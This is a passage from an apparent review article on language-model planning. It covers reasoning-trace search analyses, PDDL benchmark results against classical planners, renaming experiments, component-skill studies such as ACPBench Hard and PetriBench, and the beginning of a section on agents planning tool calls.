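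Newer models have weakened part of this case. Kambhampati and colleagues allowed that self-criticism might work if developers trained models on corrections as well as on correct answers. Reinforcement learning does something close to that when it rewards reasoning in which the model catches its own mistake. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models competition problems with no tools and no feedback, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved slightly more of them than the best classical planner. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps. A single wrong step can invalidate a plan, so to write one that long, a model must either track the state accurately or follow a very reliable method. In the blocks world, Gemini often used the old method of putting every block on the table first.

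These results refute the claim that language models cannot produce valid plans by themselves. They do not show that models can tell which of their plans are valid, because VAL checked every answer and the score counted only the valid ones. When a task has a formal description, a verifier can determine whether a plan is valid with almost no computation, so there is little reason to rely on the model's opinion. No such verifier exists for the email to the customer, so only the model or a person can check it.

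### What reasoning traces show about search

Researchers can treat a reasoning trace as the record of a search and judge how good the search was. They can do this fully only for models whose developers release the full trace, and many companies publish only summaries.

Models often return to states they have already explored. Lu and colleagues gave models the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8 in the Game of 24. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before finding 8 × (13 − 12 + 2) = 24. QwQ-32B switched back and forth between two ideas 90 times, until it ran out of tokens. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tries to prevent this by training models on search records that label every state as new or as a duplicate of an earlier one. A program then checks the labels and the final plan.

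Models also stop too early or skip part of the search. Lu and colleagues asked six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a set of items. As the number of orderings grew, every model eventually found a smaller share of them.

They use a simple calculation to explain why short tests can hide this weakness. Suppose a model has to make a series of two-way choices in a tree of depth *d*, and at each fork it has a probability *q* of not overlooking the branch it needs. If there are *m* solutions and the model's chances of finding each are independent, the probability that it finds at least one is

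1 − (1 − *q*ᵈ⁻¹)ᵐ

With *q* = 0.95 and ten solutions, the model succeeds more than 99.9% of the time at depth 11 but only 55% of the time at depth 51. With a single solution, it succeeds 60% of the time at depth 11 and 8% at depth 51. Real models probably don't overlook branches at a constant rate, and the long valid plans from newer models show that success need not fall steeply with depth. But the calculation shows how a model that sometimes overlooks branches could still get nearly perfect scores on a benchmark of short problems with many solutions.

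Backtracking can be a good or a bad sign. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 traces that the model Qwen3-8B wrote on 60 competition maths problems. In some traces the model corrected one mistake and moved on, while in others it revised repeatedly in bursts. Traces that ended in a wrong answer contained more revision and more bursts that began late. This doesn't prove that revision caused the errors, since a hard problem could easily produce both.

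Two studies of board games suggest that whether a model considers the right move matters more than how far ahead it looks. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned models' reasoning about Go life-and-death problems, where the player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones, into search trees. On the easy problems, the open model Kimi-K2.5 found the right first move 52% of the time when given four options, but 28% of the time when it had to come up with the options itself. Stronger models reached the right move earlier and spent more of their reasoning on it, and longer reasoning did not necessarily mean better search. With no options supplied, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 65% of the easy problems and 19% of the hard ones, compared with 49% and 43% for the Go program KataGo using a short search.

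*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied language models playing a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The researchers had complete reasoning traces from 14 models. On average, these models looked at most 1.8 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, while earlier research estimated that human players look four to six moves ahead. Models that considered more first moves won more games, but after accounting for this, the researchers found that looking further ahead made no detectable difference.

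The researchers then deleted parts of the traces from three models and had each model choose a move again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns, so the written reasoning affected the decision. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice differed from the original in less than 5% of turns. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well made almost no further difference.

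If a system plans only when its choice depends on the later consequences it predicts, this is evidence that much of the lookahead in these traces was not planning. But the evidence comes from a single game, and the deletions may not have removed everything the models learned by looking ahead. For example, a paragraph about a move's immediate consequences could contain a verdict, such as "this wins", that the model had reached by looking several moves further ahead.

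## How well do language models solve formal planning problems?

A formal test checks only the plan a model produces, not how the model reasons. Researchers write a program that generates problems of a chosen size, usually in PDDL, and give each problem to the model along with the rules for the actions. They then run the model's answer through a validator such as VAL. On the three-block problem, the answer "C to the table, A onto B, B onto C" fails at the third move because A is on B by then. Most planning problems have many valid plans, and a validator accepts all of them, whereas comparing answers with a single reference plan would reject valid alternatives. The model's score is its *coverage*, the number of problems for which it gave a valid plan.

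### PlanBench and the claim that language models cannot plan

*PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, applied this method to language models. It uses existing planning software to generate the questions and check the answers. Its blocks-world problems are small: they have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. The models of 2022 and 2023 still failed most of them, often with plans that looked plausible but broke a rule.

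The best-known part of the benchmark is Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but changes the names. For example, picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb". Replacing names while keeping a problem's structure is called *obfuscation*. A classical planner does equally well on both versions because it doesn't use the meanings of names. Early language models did far worse on the renamed version, and some solved none of the problems.

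Valmeekam, Kambhampati and others concluded that language models cannot plan and instead put together plans from similar text in their training data. The near-total failure of the early models fits that explanation well. A smaller drop in performance would be weaker evidence, since people who can plan would also find it harder with a verb like "attack" that means "pick up".

Results improved in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, which solved 97.8% of the ordinary blocks-world problems but only about half of the Mystery ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, which reported these results, described o1 as a huge improvement that was still far from solving the whole benchmark (an LRM is a "large reasoning model"). The problems were still tiny by the standards of classical planning, so the near-perfect score didn't show how o1 would do on problems that challenge a good planner.

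### Models and planners on 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues tested later models on much harder problems. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that no model could have seen them in training. The largest blocks-world task has 477 blocks, and some tasks have plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each prompt contained the domain and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

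Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The planner Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's satisficing track, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, and the planner LAMA solved 204. Language models have improved quickly on these tasks. Among older models, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20.

The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. In the "renamed" columns, random strings replace the names of all actions, facts and objects.

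| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
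| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

The models did best where the same few actions repeat. In Spanner, an agent walks along a one-way path, collects spanners, and uses them to tighten nuts at a gate. Each spanner works only once, but LAMA's relaxed heuristic treats one as enough for every nut, so it does not guide the planner to collect more. LAMA solved only 15 of the 45 tasks. A model that picks up every spanner on the way avoids this problem.

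Scorpion Maidu was well ahead in Rovers, where up to 29 vehicles share the work of collecting samples, taking images and sending data, and in Sokoban, where one bad push can leave a box stuck for good. But the models did not fall behind in every domain that punishes a lack of foresight. In Floortile, robots cannot cross tiles they have painted, so they can trap themselves, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of these tasks than Scorpion Maidu did. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to solve nine tasks in Miconic, even though a lift can serve everyone by a very simple routine and all three classical planners solved every task. Some Miconic plans run to more than 1,400 steps, so the difficulty was probably writing out such a long plan without a mistake.

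Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is too small to show which is better. Each model attempted each task only once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks after the renaming, even though the renaming is very unlikely to have made them easier. Differences of a few tasks per domain are therefore probably due to chance, but the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 is far too large for chance to explain.

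### What happens when the names mean nothing

Renaming hurt every model that could solve the original tasks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Gemini also wrote far more reasoning on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. So meaningful names still help, but the strongest model can solve almost as many tasks without them if it reasons for longer.

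Renaming does not fully hide a problem. Sokoban, for example, is still recognisable as a grid in which some things push others. Corrêa and colleagues examined the reasoning that the Gemini models make available and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. In the domains it recognised, the model may have used strategies from its training data.

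Renaming lowered Gemini's total by seven both in the domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it did not (from 141 to 134). If recognition were the main reason for Gemini's success, the total should have fallen further in the four domains it did not recognise. Gemini could have recognised a domain without writing this down, but the result is still good evidence that it can work from the formal rules alone.

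Newer models have also done well on the original Mystery problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of a sample without a planner, while GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. Renaming is unlikely to explain the low score, because GPT-5.4 also solved just 49% of logistics problems and 21% of depot problems. The older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% across the four PlanBench tasks in the study, against 28% for GPT-5.4, so the amount of reasoning each model did before answering may matter more here than its ability. These scores are less reliable than VAL's because GPT-5-mini judged each plan by comparing it with a reference answer, and such a judge can reject a valid plan that differs from the reference.

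### The cost of planning with a language model

The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time, even where their coverage is as good. The coverage results therefore reflect unequal computing resources, and the planners might have solved more tasks with as much computation as the models used.

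A planner is the better choice for a company that plans thousands of similar deliveries a day, once somebody has written the PDDL. A model makes more sense for a one-off problem that would take an expert a day to formalise. It may also be possible to avoid running the model on every problem. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning in the LLM Era* for having language models generate planners, which can then run with little further help from the model.

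### Why some studies find much weaker planning

Three studies seem to contradict these results. In *SokoBench* (2026), Monti, Nicolini and colleagues found that reasoning models fail at a trivial version of Sokoban once the solution takes more than about 25 moves. In Schepanowski and Ling's 8-puzzle study, the best model solved fewer than a third of the puzzles at the first attempt. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi state in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) that language models perform poorly on classical planning in general. The tests were very different, as the table shows.

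| Test | Models | Output limit | Tools | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 competition tasks | GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | each provider's default | none | best model solved 68% |
| Sokoban corridors | DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss 120B, GPT-5-mini | 32,768 tokens | none in the main test | accuracy drops beyond about 25 moves |
| 8-puzzle | GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 64,000 tokens and 30 minutes | no code; feedback in some tests | best model solved 30% at the first attempt |
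| Renamed blocks world | Qwen 2.5-72B | 2,048 tokens | none | 67.5%, falling to 40% with every name replaced |

(The methods section of *SokoBench* lists GPT-5, but the results are for GPT-5-mini.)

Monti and colleagues ran 80 Sokoban maps, eight times each. Each map is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The player solves it by moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal, so the model only has to work out how many moves that takes. They accepted only the exact shortest answer.

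They attribute most of the errors to counting. If a model has a 2% chance of losing count at each cell, it will solve a 25-cell corridor 60% of the time and a 100-cell corridor only 13% of the time. This rough calculation does not explain why GPT-5-mini did unusually well on 50-cell corridors. The token limit probably wasn't the main obstacle. Correct answers needed only about 30 to 50 more tokens for each extra cell, and the models that ran out of tokens had mostly got stuck repeating themselves.

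The best evidence that counting was the problem comes from a second experiment, in which GPT-5-mini wrote a PDDL description of the corridor and a classical planner solved it. Accuracy improved only modestly, even though the planner did nearly all the planning. Only seven of the 320 runs produced a syntax error, and in most of the other failures the planner correctly solved a corridor of the wrong length. The competition tasks do not involve this kind of counting, because their PDDL names every location. *SokoBench* therefore provides little evidence about whether models can plan, but it reveals a weakness that would matter to any agent that has to read a map drawn in text.

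The low scores on the 8-puzzle are harder to attribute to differences between models, because the same models appear in both studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 of the 360 competition tasks but only one of the 50 sliding-tile puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of the puzzles only when the prompt included worked examples of a simple search, and 8% with plain instructions.

Part of the gap comes from the rules of the test. Schepanowski and Ling counted a plan as failed if it returned to an earlier board, which VAL would allow. The limits may also have cut off some attempts, since even the successful runs of GPT-5-Thinking in its best condition used about 38,000 tokens per attempt. But many attempts failed because of illegal moves. In a sliding puzzle, the legal moves change after every step, and the answer was only a list of tile numbers, which didn't show the model where each tile was. A blocks-world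 plan is easier to get right because the usual method works from any starting position and most of the blocks stay in place at each step.

Schepanowski and Ling also tried to spare the models from tracking the board. A program showed the model the current board and a list of legal moves, the model chose one, and the program updated the board and asked again. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every trial, which ended the attempt. The researchers conclude that the models were weak at planning even when they did not have to track the board. Another possible explanation is that each new request included the previous move but none of the model's earlier reasoning. A model that had found a complete solution would have lost it after one move and had to plan again, and the new plan could easily begin by undoing that move, even if both plans were good.

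A follow-up suggests that the newest models largely avoid illegal moves. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, used larger 4-by-4 boards, some with blocked cells, and asked for a complete solution in one response, without tools or feedback. The 320 boards had shortest solutions of 10 to 40 moves. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 and a version of OpenAI's Astra solved every board in all three trials, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84% and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 56%.

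To be certain of the shortest solution, Cheng and Ling chose boards that can be solved without ever moving a tile further from its final position. Many ordinary sliding puzzles require such moves, so the new boards were easier in this respect and the comparison with the earlier study is not exact. Still, a model that writes hundreds of long solutions without an illegal move can clearly keep track of a board.

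Debnath and colleagues wanted to separate the difficulty of a planning problem's structure from the difficulty of understanding its names. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 small blocks world problems five times, starting with ordinary names for actions and facts and replacing more of them with meaningless ones each time. The shortest plans had at most ten steps and stayed the same throughout. The model solved 67.5% of the problems with ordinary names, 62.5% with a quarter of the names replaced, 47.5% with half replaced, 37.5% with three-quarters replaced and 40% with all of them replaced.

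Because nothing else about the problems changed, the drop must come from the names. The relative drop is also about the same as DeepSeek-R1's on the competition tasks. The two studies therefore agree on the effect of renaming but differ on how well language models plan in general. The October 2026 study adds little evidence on that second question, because it tested only one model, a non-reasoning model from 2024 that had room for only a short answer.

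Debnath and colleagues measured structural difficulty by the length of the shortest plan, and showed that a classical heuristic can rank problems by this length very accurately without solving them. This measure has limits, because a long plan can be easy if it repeats one pattern, as in the Spanner domain. In their own logistics tests, Qwen failed almost every problem regardless of plan length.

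### Newer models on puzzles with pictures and shapes

Success with formal descriptions has not carried over to every kind of puzzle, even for models from late 2026. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Terra on puzzles about laying railway track, shown as images. In 525 runs, the model copied the whole board correctly when asked to, but its first layout for the same puzzle failed 77% of the time. Misreading the board, which was the main problem in the Sokoban corridors, cannot explain most of these failures.

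GPT-6 Astra had a similar difficulty with *MindTopo* (2026), a set of puzzles about properties such as enclosure and knots. People solved nearly all of the easy planning puzzles, while the model solved 82% of them and only 18% of the hard ones. Neither benchmark tests formal planning or includes a classical planner for comparison. But they do show that a model can do very well in PDDL domains, many of which have been in the research literature for decades, and still struggle to plan in an unfamiliar setting.

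### Shortest plans, time, quantities and impossible goals

The models are much weaker at finding a shortest plan, which the competition tasks did not require. In Cheng and Ling's sliding-puzzle study, Astra solved every board but found a shortest solution only 27% of the time, and Opus 5.5 found one 10% of the time. When the shortest solution had 40 moves, Astra typically used more than 60. On boards that needed 50 or 60 moves, it used about 71 more than necessary.

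Google DeepMind researchers have claimed better results in the blocks world. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro problems with up to 220 goal blocks, each buried in a separate tower. Gemini produced valid plans for about 58% of these problems and shortest plans for 21%, although they wrote in their abstract that models track the shortest possible plan length "with near-perfect precision".

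These problems also need less search than their size suggests. Because no two goal blocks share a tower, the model can always find a shortest plan by uncovering and stacking the goal blocks one at a time. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, which made the order matter, Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems but found a shortest plan for only 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. A classical planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each.

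Much less is known about planning with time and quantities. In *temporal planning*, actions take time and can overlap, as when two lorries drive at once. In *numeric planning*, the state includes amounts such as fuel. Corrêa and colleagues list both as open challenges. *LexiCon* (2025) is a benchmark for planning under temporal constraints described in ordinary language. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), by Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, tests planning with quantities in one of its five domains, which involves assigning internet traffic to servers with limited capacity. This domain was not systematically harder for the models than the classical ones, but it has only ten tasks, and the researchers chose older models that do not reason at length.

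The same study included tasks that have no solution, such as a delivery to a city whose only lorry is missing. A good planner should recognise these, but a coverage score does not measure this because it counts only valid plans. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that o1-preview, the first public version of o1, had recognised only 27% of unsolvable blocks-world problems in earlier tests. The older models they tested did worse. When asked to write a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable, these models recognised an unsolvable task in 22 of 240 runs, and 13 of those 22 runs were on a single task in which a robot had no working gripper.

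## Which component skills of planning are strong, and which are weak?

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that the models that missed so many impossible tasks also almost never called a solvable one impossible, so the models seem to have treated every task as solvable. To recognize an impossible delivery, a model has to work out which states it can ever reach. Planning also requires other skills, and a failing score does not show which one was missing. A plan with one misread precondition gets the same zero as a plan that never came near the goal, although the two failures need different remedies.

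### Eight questions about one delivery

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) splits planning into eight tasks that classical planners routinely perform. A small example can illustrate all eight. A package and a lorry are at a depot, and a plane is at the airport in the same city. The lorry can drive only between the depot and that airport. The plane can fly only between that airport and one in another city, where the package has to go.

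| Task | Question | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Which actions are possible now? | load the lorry; drive it to the first airport; fly the plane to the second |
| Progression | What changes when the lorry is loaded? | "package in lorry" becomes true and "package at depot" false |
| Reachability | Which fact can never become true? | the lorry is at the second airport |
| Action reachability | Which action can never become possible? | unloading the plane at the depot |
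| Validation | Which step fails first in "load the lorry, drive to the airport, load the plane"? | the third, because the package is still in the lorry |
| Justification | A plan starts by flying the empty plane away and back. Which steps are unnecessary? | both flights |
| Landmarks | What must become true in every plan? | the package is in the lorry |
| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer? | loading the lorry |

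The benchmark has ten questions per task in each of 13 domains, or 1,040 in all. Many questions have several correct answers, so Kokel and colleagues use a planner to check the models' answers. If a model answers that a fact can never become true, the planner searches for a plan that makes it true, and the answer is wrong if such a plan is found. To check a landmark, the planner looks for a plan that avoids it.

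They tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them.

| Task | GPT-4o (2024) | o1-preview (2024) | DeepSeek R1 (2025) | GPT-OSS 120B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 78 | 89 | 77 | 79 |
| Next action | 55 | 80 | 36 | 78 |
| Validation | 62 | 26 | 53 | 70 |
| Reachability | 32 | 66 | 24 | 68 |
| Landmarks | 29 | 56 | 20 | 49 |
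| Justification | 54 | 46 | 52 | 5 |
| Applicability | 25 | 44 | 5 | 0 |
| Action reachability | 1 | 12 | 1 | 13 |

Some of the low scores probably come from the test's rules. Kokel and colleagues limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT-OSS models, which is very little for a reasoning model. DeepSeek R1 scored 5% on applicability, yet it solved 157 of the 360 competition tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set, and each solution had to use only actions that were possible at that step. The applicability task also required models to list every possible action. With partial credit, o1-preview's score would rise from 44% to 57%.

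o1-preview's 26% on validation is also misleading. 86% of its wrong answers were off by a single step, so it usually found roughly the right place in the plan. It erred in both directions, so confusion over whether to count from zero or one cannot fully explain the errors.

Even the correct answers on action reachability are unimpressive. Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers, nine were "None", for problems in which every action can eventually become possible, and four others relied on the fact that a block cannot be stacked on itself.

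### One ability or two?

Uneven scores could mean that planning involves separate abilities, or only that some questions are harder than others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these explanations apart in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave all 1,040 questions to open models from three families: Qwen (up to 27 billion parameters), Gemma 4 (up to 12 billion) and Granite 3.3 (up to 8 billion). The models answered directly, after written reasoning, or as agents that kept files listing states to explore, states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers.

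The researchers analysed the results with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Here, each combination of a model and a way of answering counts as one test-taker. In the simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is

σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 88% if ability is two units higher than difficulty, and falls to 12% if it is two units lower.

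If a question needs two abilities, there are two natural ways to combine them. A *compensatory* formula adds them before applying σ, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other (*Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) compares the two kinds). A *non-compensatory* formula works out a probability for each ability and multiplies them:

σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

| θ₁ − *b*₁ | θ₂ − *b*₂ | Chance of success if multiplied | Chance of success if added |
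|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 6% | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 88% |
| 10 | −2 | 12% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 49% | 98% |

When the probabilities are multiplied, a test-taker with a 12% chance of success on the second ability cannot exceed 12% overall without improving that ability, however strong the first is.

Huang and colleagues tested how well each formula predicted answers they had held back. The formula with one ability and the formula that added two abilities each predicted 84.7% of them correctly. Multiplying two abilities raised this to 86.1%, and including a third or fourth barely helped.

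That is a small improvement, and this comparison used only 27 test-takers. The researchers also cite two criteria that penalise extra parameters, and both favoured the formula that multiplies two abilities. But the Bayesian information criterion, one of the two, depends on the sample size, and the published values correspond to a sample of nine. With a sample of 27, it would favour the formula with a single ability.

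They call the first ability *operational reasoning*. It matters most for validation, progression and applicability, which concern individual steps. The second, *structural enumeration*, matters most for reachability, action reachability and landmarks, which concern everything that could happen. The estimates for the two abilities responded very differently to larger models and more reasoning:

| Change | Effect on operational reasoning | Effect on structural enumeration |
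|---|---|---|
| One-unit increase in the logarithm of model size | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Written reasoning instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Agent with files instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

So skill at individual steps improved with size and written reasoning, while skill at reachability and landmarks hardly changed. Scores on the reachability and landmark tasks still rose. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B answered 56.9% of the reachability questions correctly, about twice the average for all test-takers. Reachability questions also require understanding individual steps, and under the formula, most of the improvement counts as skill at individual steps.

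The second ability may really be the ability to find answers without being offered any, which is not quite what its name suggests. The researchers estimate that applicability demands more of it than reachability or landmarks do, even though applicability concerns only the current state. On average, the models answered only 3% of open-ended action reachability questions correctly. They chose the right one of four options 66% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so they could often recognise an impossible action that they could not come up with themselves.

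### What happened when researchers supplied the missing list

To test their interpretation, Huang and colleagues used a planner to list the reachable facts or actions and added this list to the prompt, without stating the answer. They also had the model write a program to produce such a list. In a third variant, the model analysed its failed attempts and tried again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3.5-27B.

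| Task | Written reasoning | Own program | Full list supplied | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 56.9 | 35.4 | 70.0 | 63.1 |
| Landmarks | 53.8 | 22.3 | 52.3 | 65.4 |
| Action reachability | 6.9 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 7.7 |

The list helped with reachability. Irrelevant text of similar length made no difference, and a list altered to support a wrong answer reduced accuracy by about 23 percentage points, so the model was using the information. A partial list also lowered accuracy, probably because the model assumed that facts missing from the list were unreachable. Gemma 4 12B improved by a similar amount with the full list.

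The other two tasks, landmarks and action reachability, support the interpretation less well. Performance on landmarks did not improve, which is unsurprising because a list of reachable facts does not show which of them every plan must pass through. For action reachability, any action missing from a complete list is a correct answer, yet the model got only 10% right. Huang and colleagues shortened or summarised very long lists, which may explain some of these failures. They also conclude that only changing the source of the list affects the second ability, but repeated attempts also raised their estimate of that ability and helped with landmarks far more than the list did.

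The model's own programs usually failed because they described the problem incorrectly. An agent made a similar mistake in a delivery problem when Huang and colleagues asked it to name an action that could never become possible. It named a flight between two airports that the plane could have made immediately, because it had wrongly decided that one of them was not an airport. It had written a reminder to check for other airports but never did. The researchers present this as a failure of structural enumeration, but the agent's error was to misclassify a location whose type was stated in the problem description.

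### Do stronger models have the same weakness?

None of these models had more than 27 billion parameters, and Corrêa and colleagues found that much stronger models can solve hard planning problems. The weakness may be limited to smaller models, or stronger models may get around it with strategies for particular domains. For example, a model that puts every block on the table before building the towers does not have to work out which states it can reach.

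*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill more directly, using newly generated Petri nets. A Petri net has places that hold counters, and each action removes counters from some places and adds them to others. In one task, the model must give the exact number of different states reachable within a given number of actions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

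| Model and reasoning effort | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, high | 13.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 75.0 | 37.8 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 94.0 | 81.8 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 98.2 | 95.8 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 95.5 | 91.8 | 72.2 |

Stronger models can therefore explore many possible states systematically, even in problems they are very unlikely to have seen before. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model did no better than Gemma. Reasoning effort made a very large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Koussios and colleagues switched off its built-in reasoning, the model scored close to chance across the benchmark, even when they asked it to write out its steps.

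Counting the states within a few steps is still easier than showing that something can never happen. Deciding whether a net can ever reach a state in which no action is possible is closer to reachability. On the hard versions of this question, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 92% correctly at extra-high effort but only 51.5% at medium effort, which is about chance for a yes-or-no question. Reasoning also helped GPT-5.4 with mazes in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026). Of 28 mazes without a path, it wrongly said that one existed in 25 when it did not reason first, and in 6 with medium reasoning.

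Koussios and colleagues also examined 2,960 wrong answers. With more reasoning effort, search errors became less common, while errors in carrying out individual steps stayed about as common. This is nearly the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found. However, an AI model classified the errors, and the sample included at most three wrong answers from each combination of conditions.

Strong models still have trouble with constraints that apply to a whole problem. In *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), the best score on 22 spatial tasks was 57.6%, and the most common failure was an answer that looked plausible in each part but broke a rule about the whole. Giving the models more tokens soon brought little further improvement.

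The evidence suggests that the weakness comes largely from limited ability and too little reasoning. The evidence does not show whether the strongest models rely on this skill when they plan or use familiar strategies instead.

To find out whether only small models reason poorly about reachability, researchers could give models of several sizes from one family, including very large ones, two tasks on the same problem: writing a plan and naming facts that can never become true. Some domains would be familiar, and others would be new and contain dead ends that a model can avoid only by checking what it can still reach. Bohnet and colleagues have already disguised the blocks world by turning its problems into abstract changes to a graph. If only small models have this weakness, scores on both tasks should rise with size in both kinds of domain. If large models rely on familiar strategies, they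 should write valid plans in the familiar domains even though they answer reachability questions poorly, and fail far more often in the new ones.

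## How do agents plan a sequence of tool calls, and how well do they do it?

A formal planning problem comes with a complete description, so a program can work out what its actions could lead to before taking any. An agent that books a trip starts with much less information. It has to look up which trains still have seats, and the answer may have changed by the time it tries to pay.

### What changes when an agent uses tools

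Suppose three friends in the Chinese city of Hefei want to spend one night in Nanjing on fixed dates, for at most 3,000 yuan. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample itinerary for such a trip that costs 2,923 yuan: 402 for trains, 211 for taxis, 882 for two hotel rooms, 1,338 for meals and 90 for entry tickets.

To plan such a trip, an agent makes *tool calls*. Each call names a program and gives it inputs, such as a date and a destination. The agent can only guess the result until it makes the call. In the sample itinerary, the friends reach the Nanjing Museum at 8:37 and wait for it to open at 9:00. The agent could plan for that wait only after looking up the opening hours.

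Calls can also fail. A hotel may sell out between the search and the booking, or a tool may return a wrong price with no sign of an error. An agent can repeat a search many times, but it cannot undo some calls, such as the purchase of non-refundable train tickets.

The calls depend on one another, too. Taxi fares depend on the hotel's address, and whether the friends can afford the hotel depends on the price of everything else. If the hotel allows free cancellation and the railway does not, a careful agent looks everything up, totals the costs, books the hotel and buys the train tickets last. An agent that buys the tickets first could waste 402 yuan if every hotel is full.

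### Deciding one call at a time

The simplest arrangement is the loop of *ReAct* (2022), in which the model writes some reasoning, makes a call and reads the result before it chooses the next one. If *A* is the set of actions available to the agent and *L* is the set of all possible texts, a ReAct agent chooses from *A* ∪ *L*. Writing a text changes nothing in the outside world, but it can guide later choices. On the Nanjing trip, the loop might run like this:

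1. The model writes that an early arrival would leave more time for sightseeing, and searches for trains.
2. It sees a train that arrives at 7:14 for 67 yuan a person, and searches for hotels.
3. It sees a hotel at 441 yuan a room, and looks up the taxi fare from the station.
4. It continues in this way until the trip is complete.

The model can use the latest result when making each choice, but nothing makes it plan the trip as a whole. It could settle on a birthday dinner at 294 yuan a person before looking up what the hotel costs.

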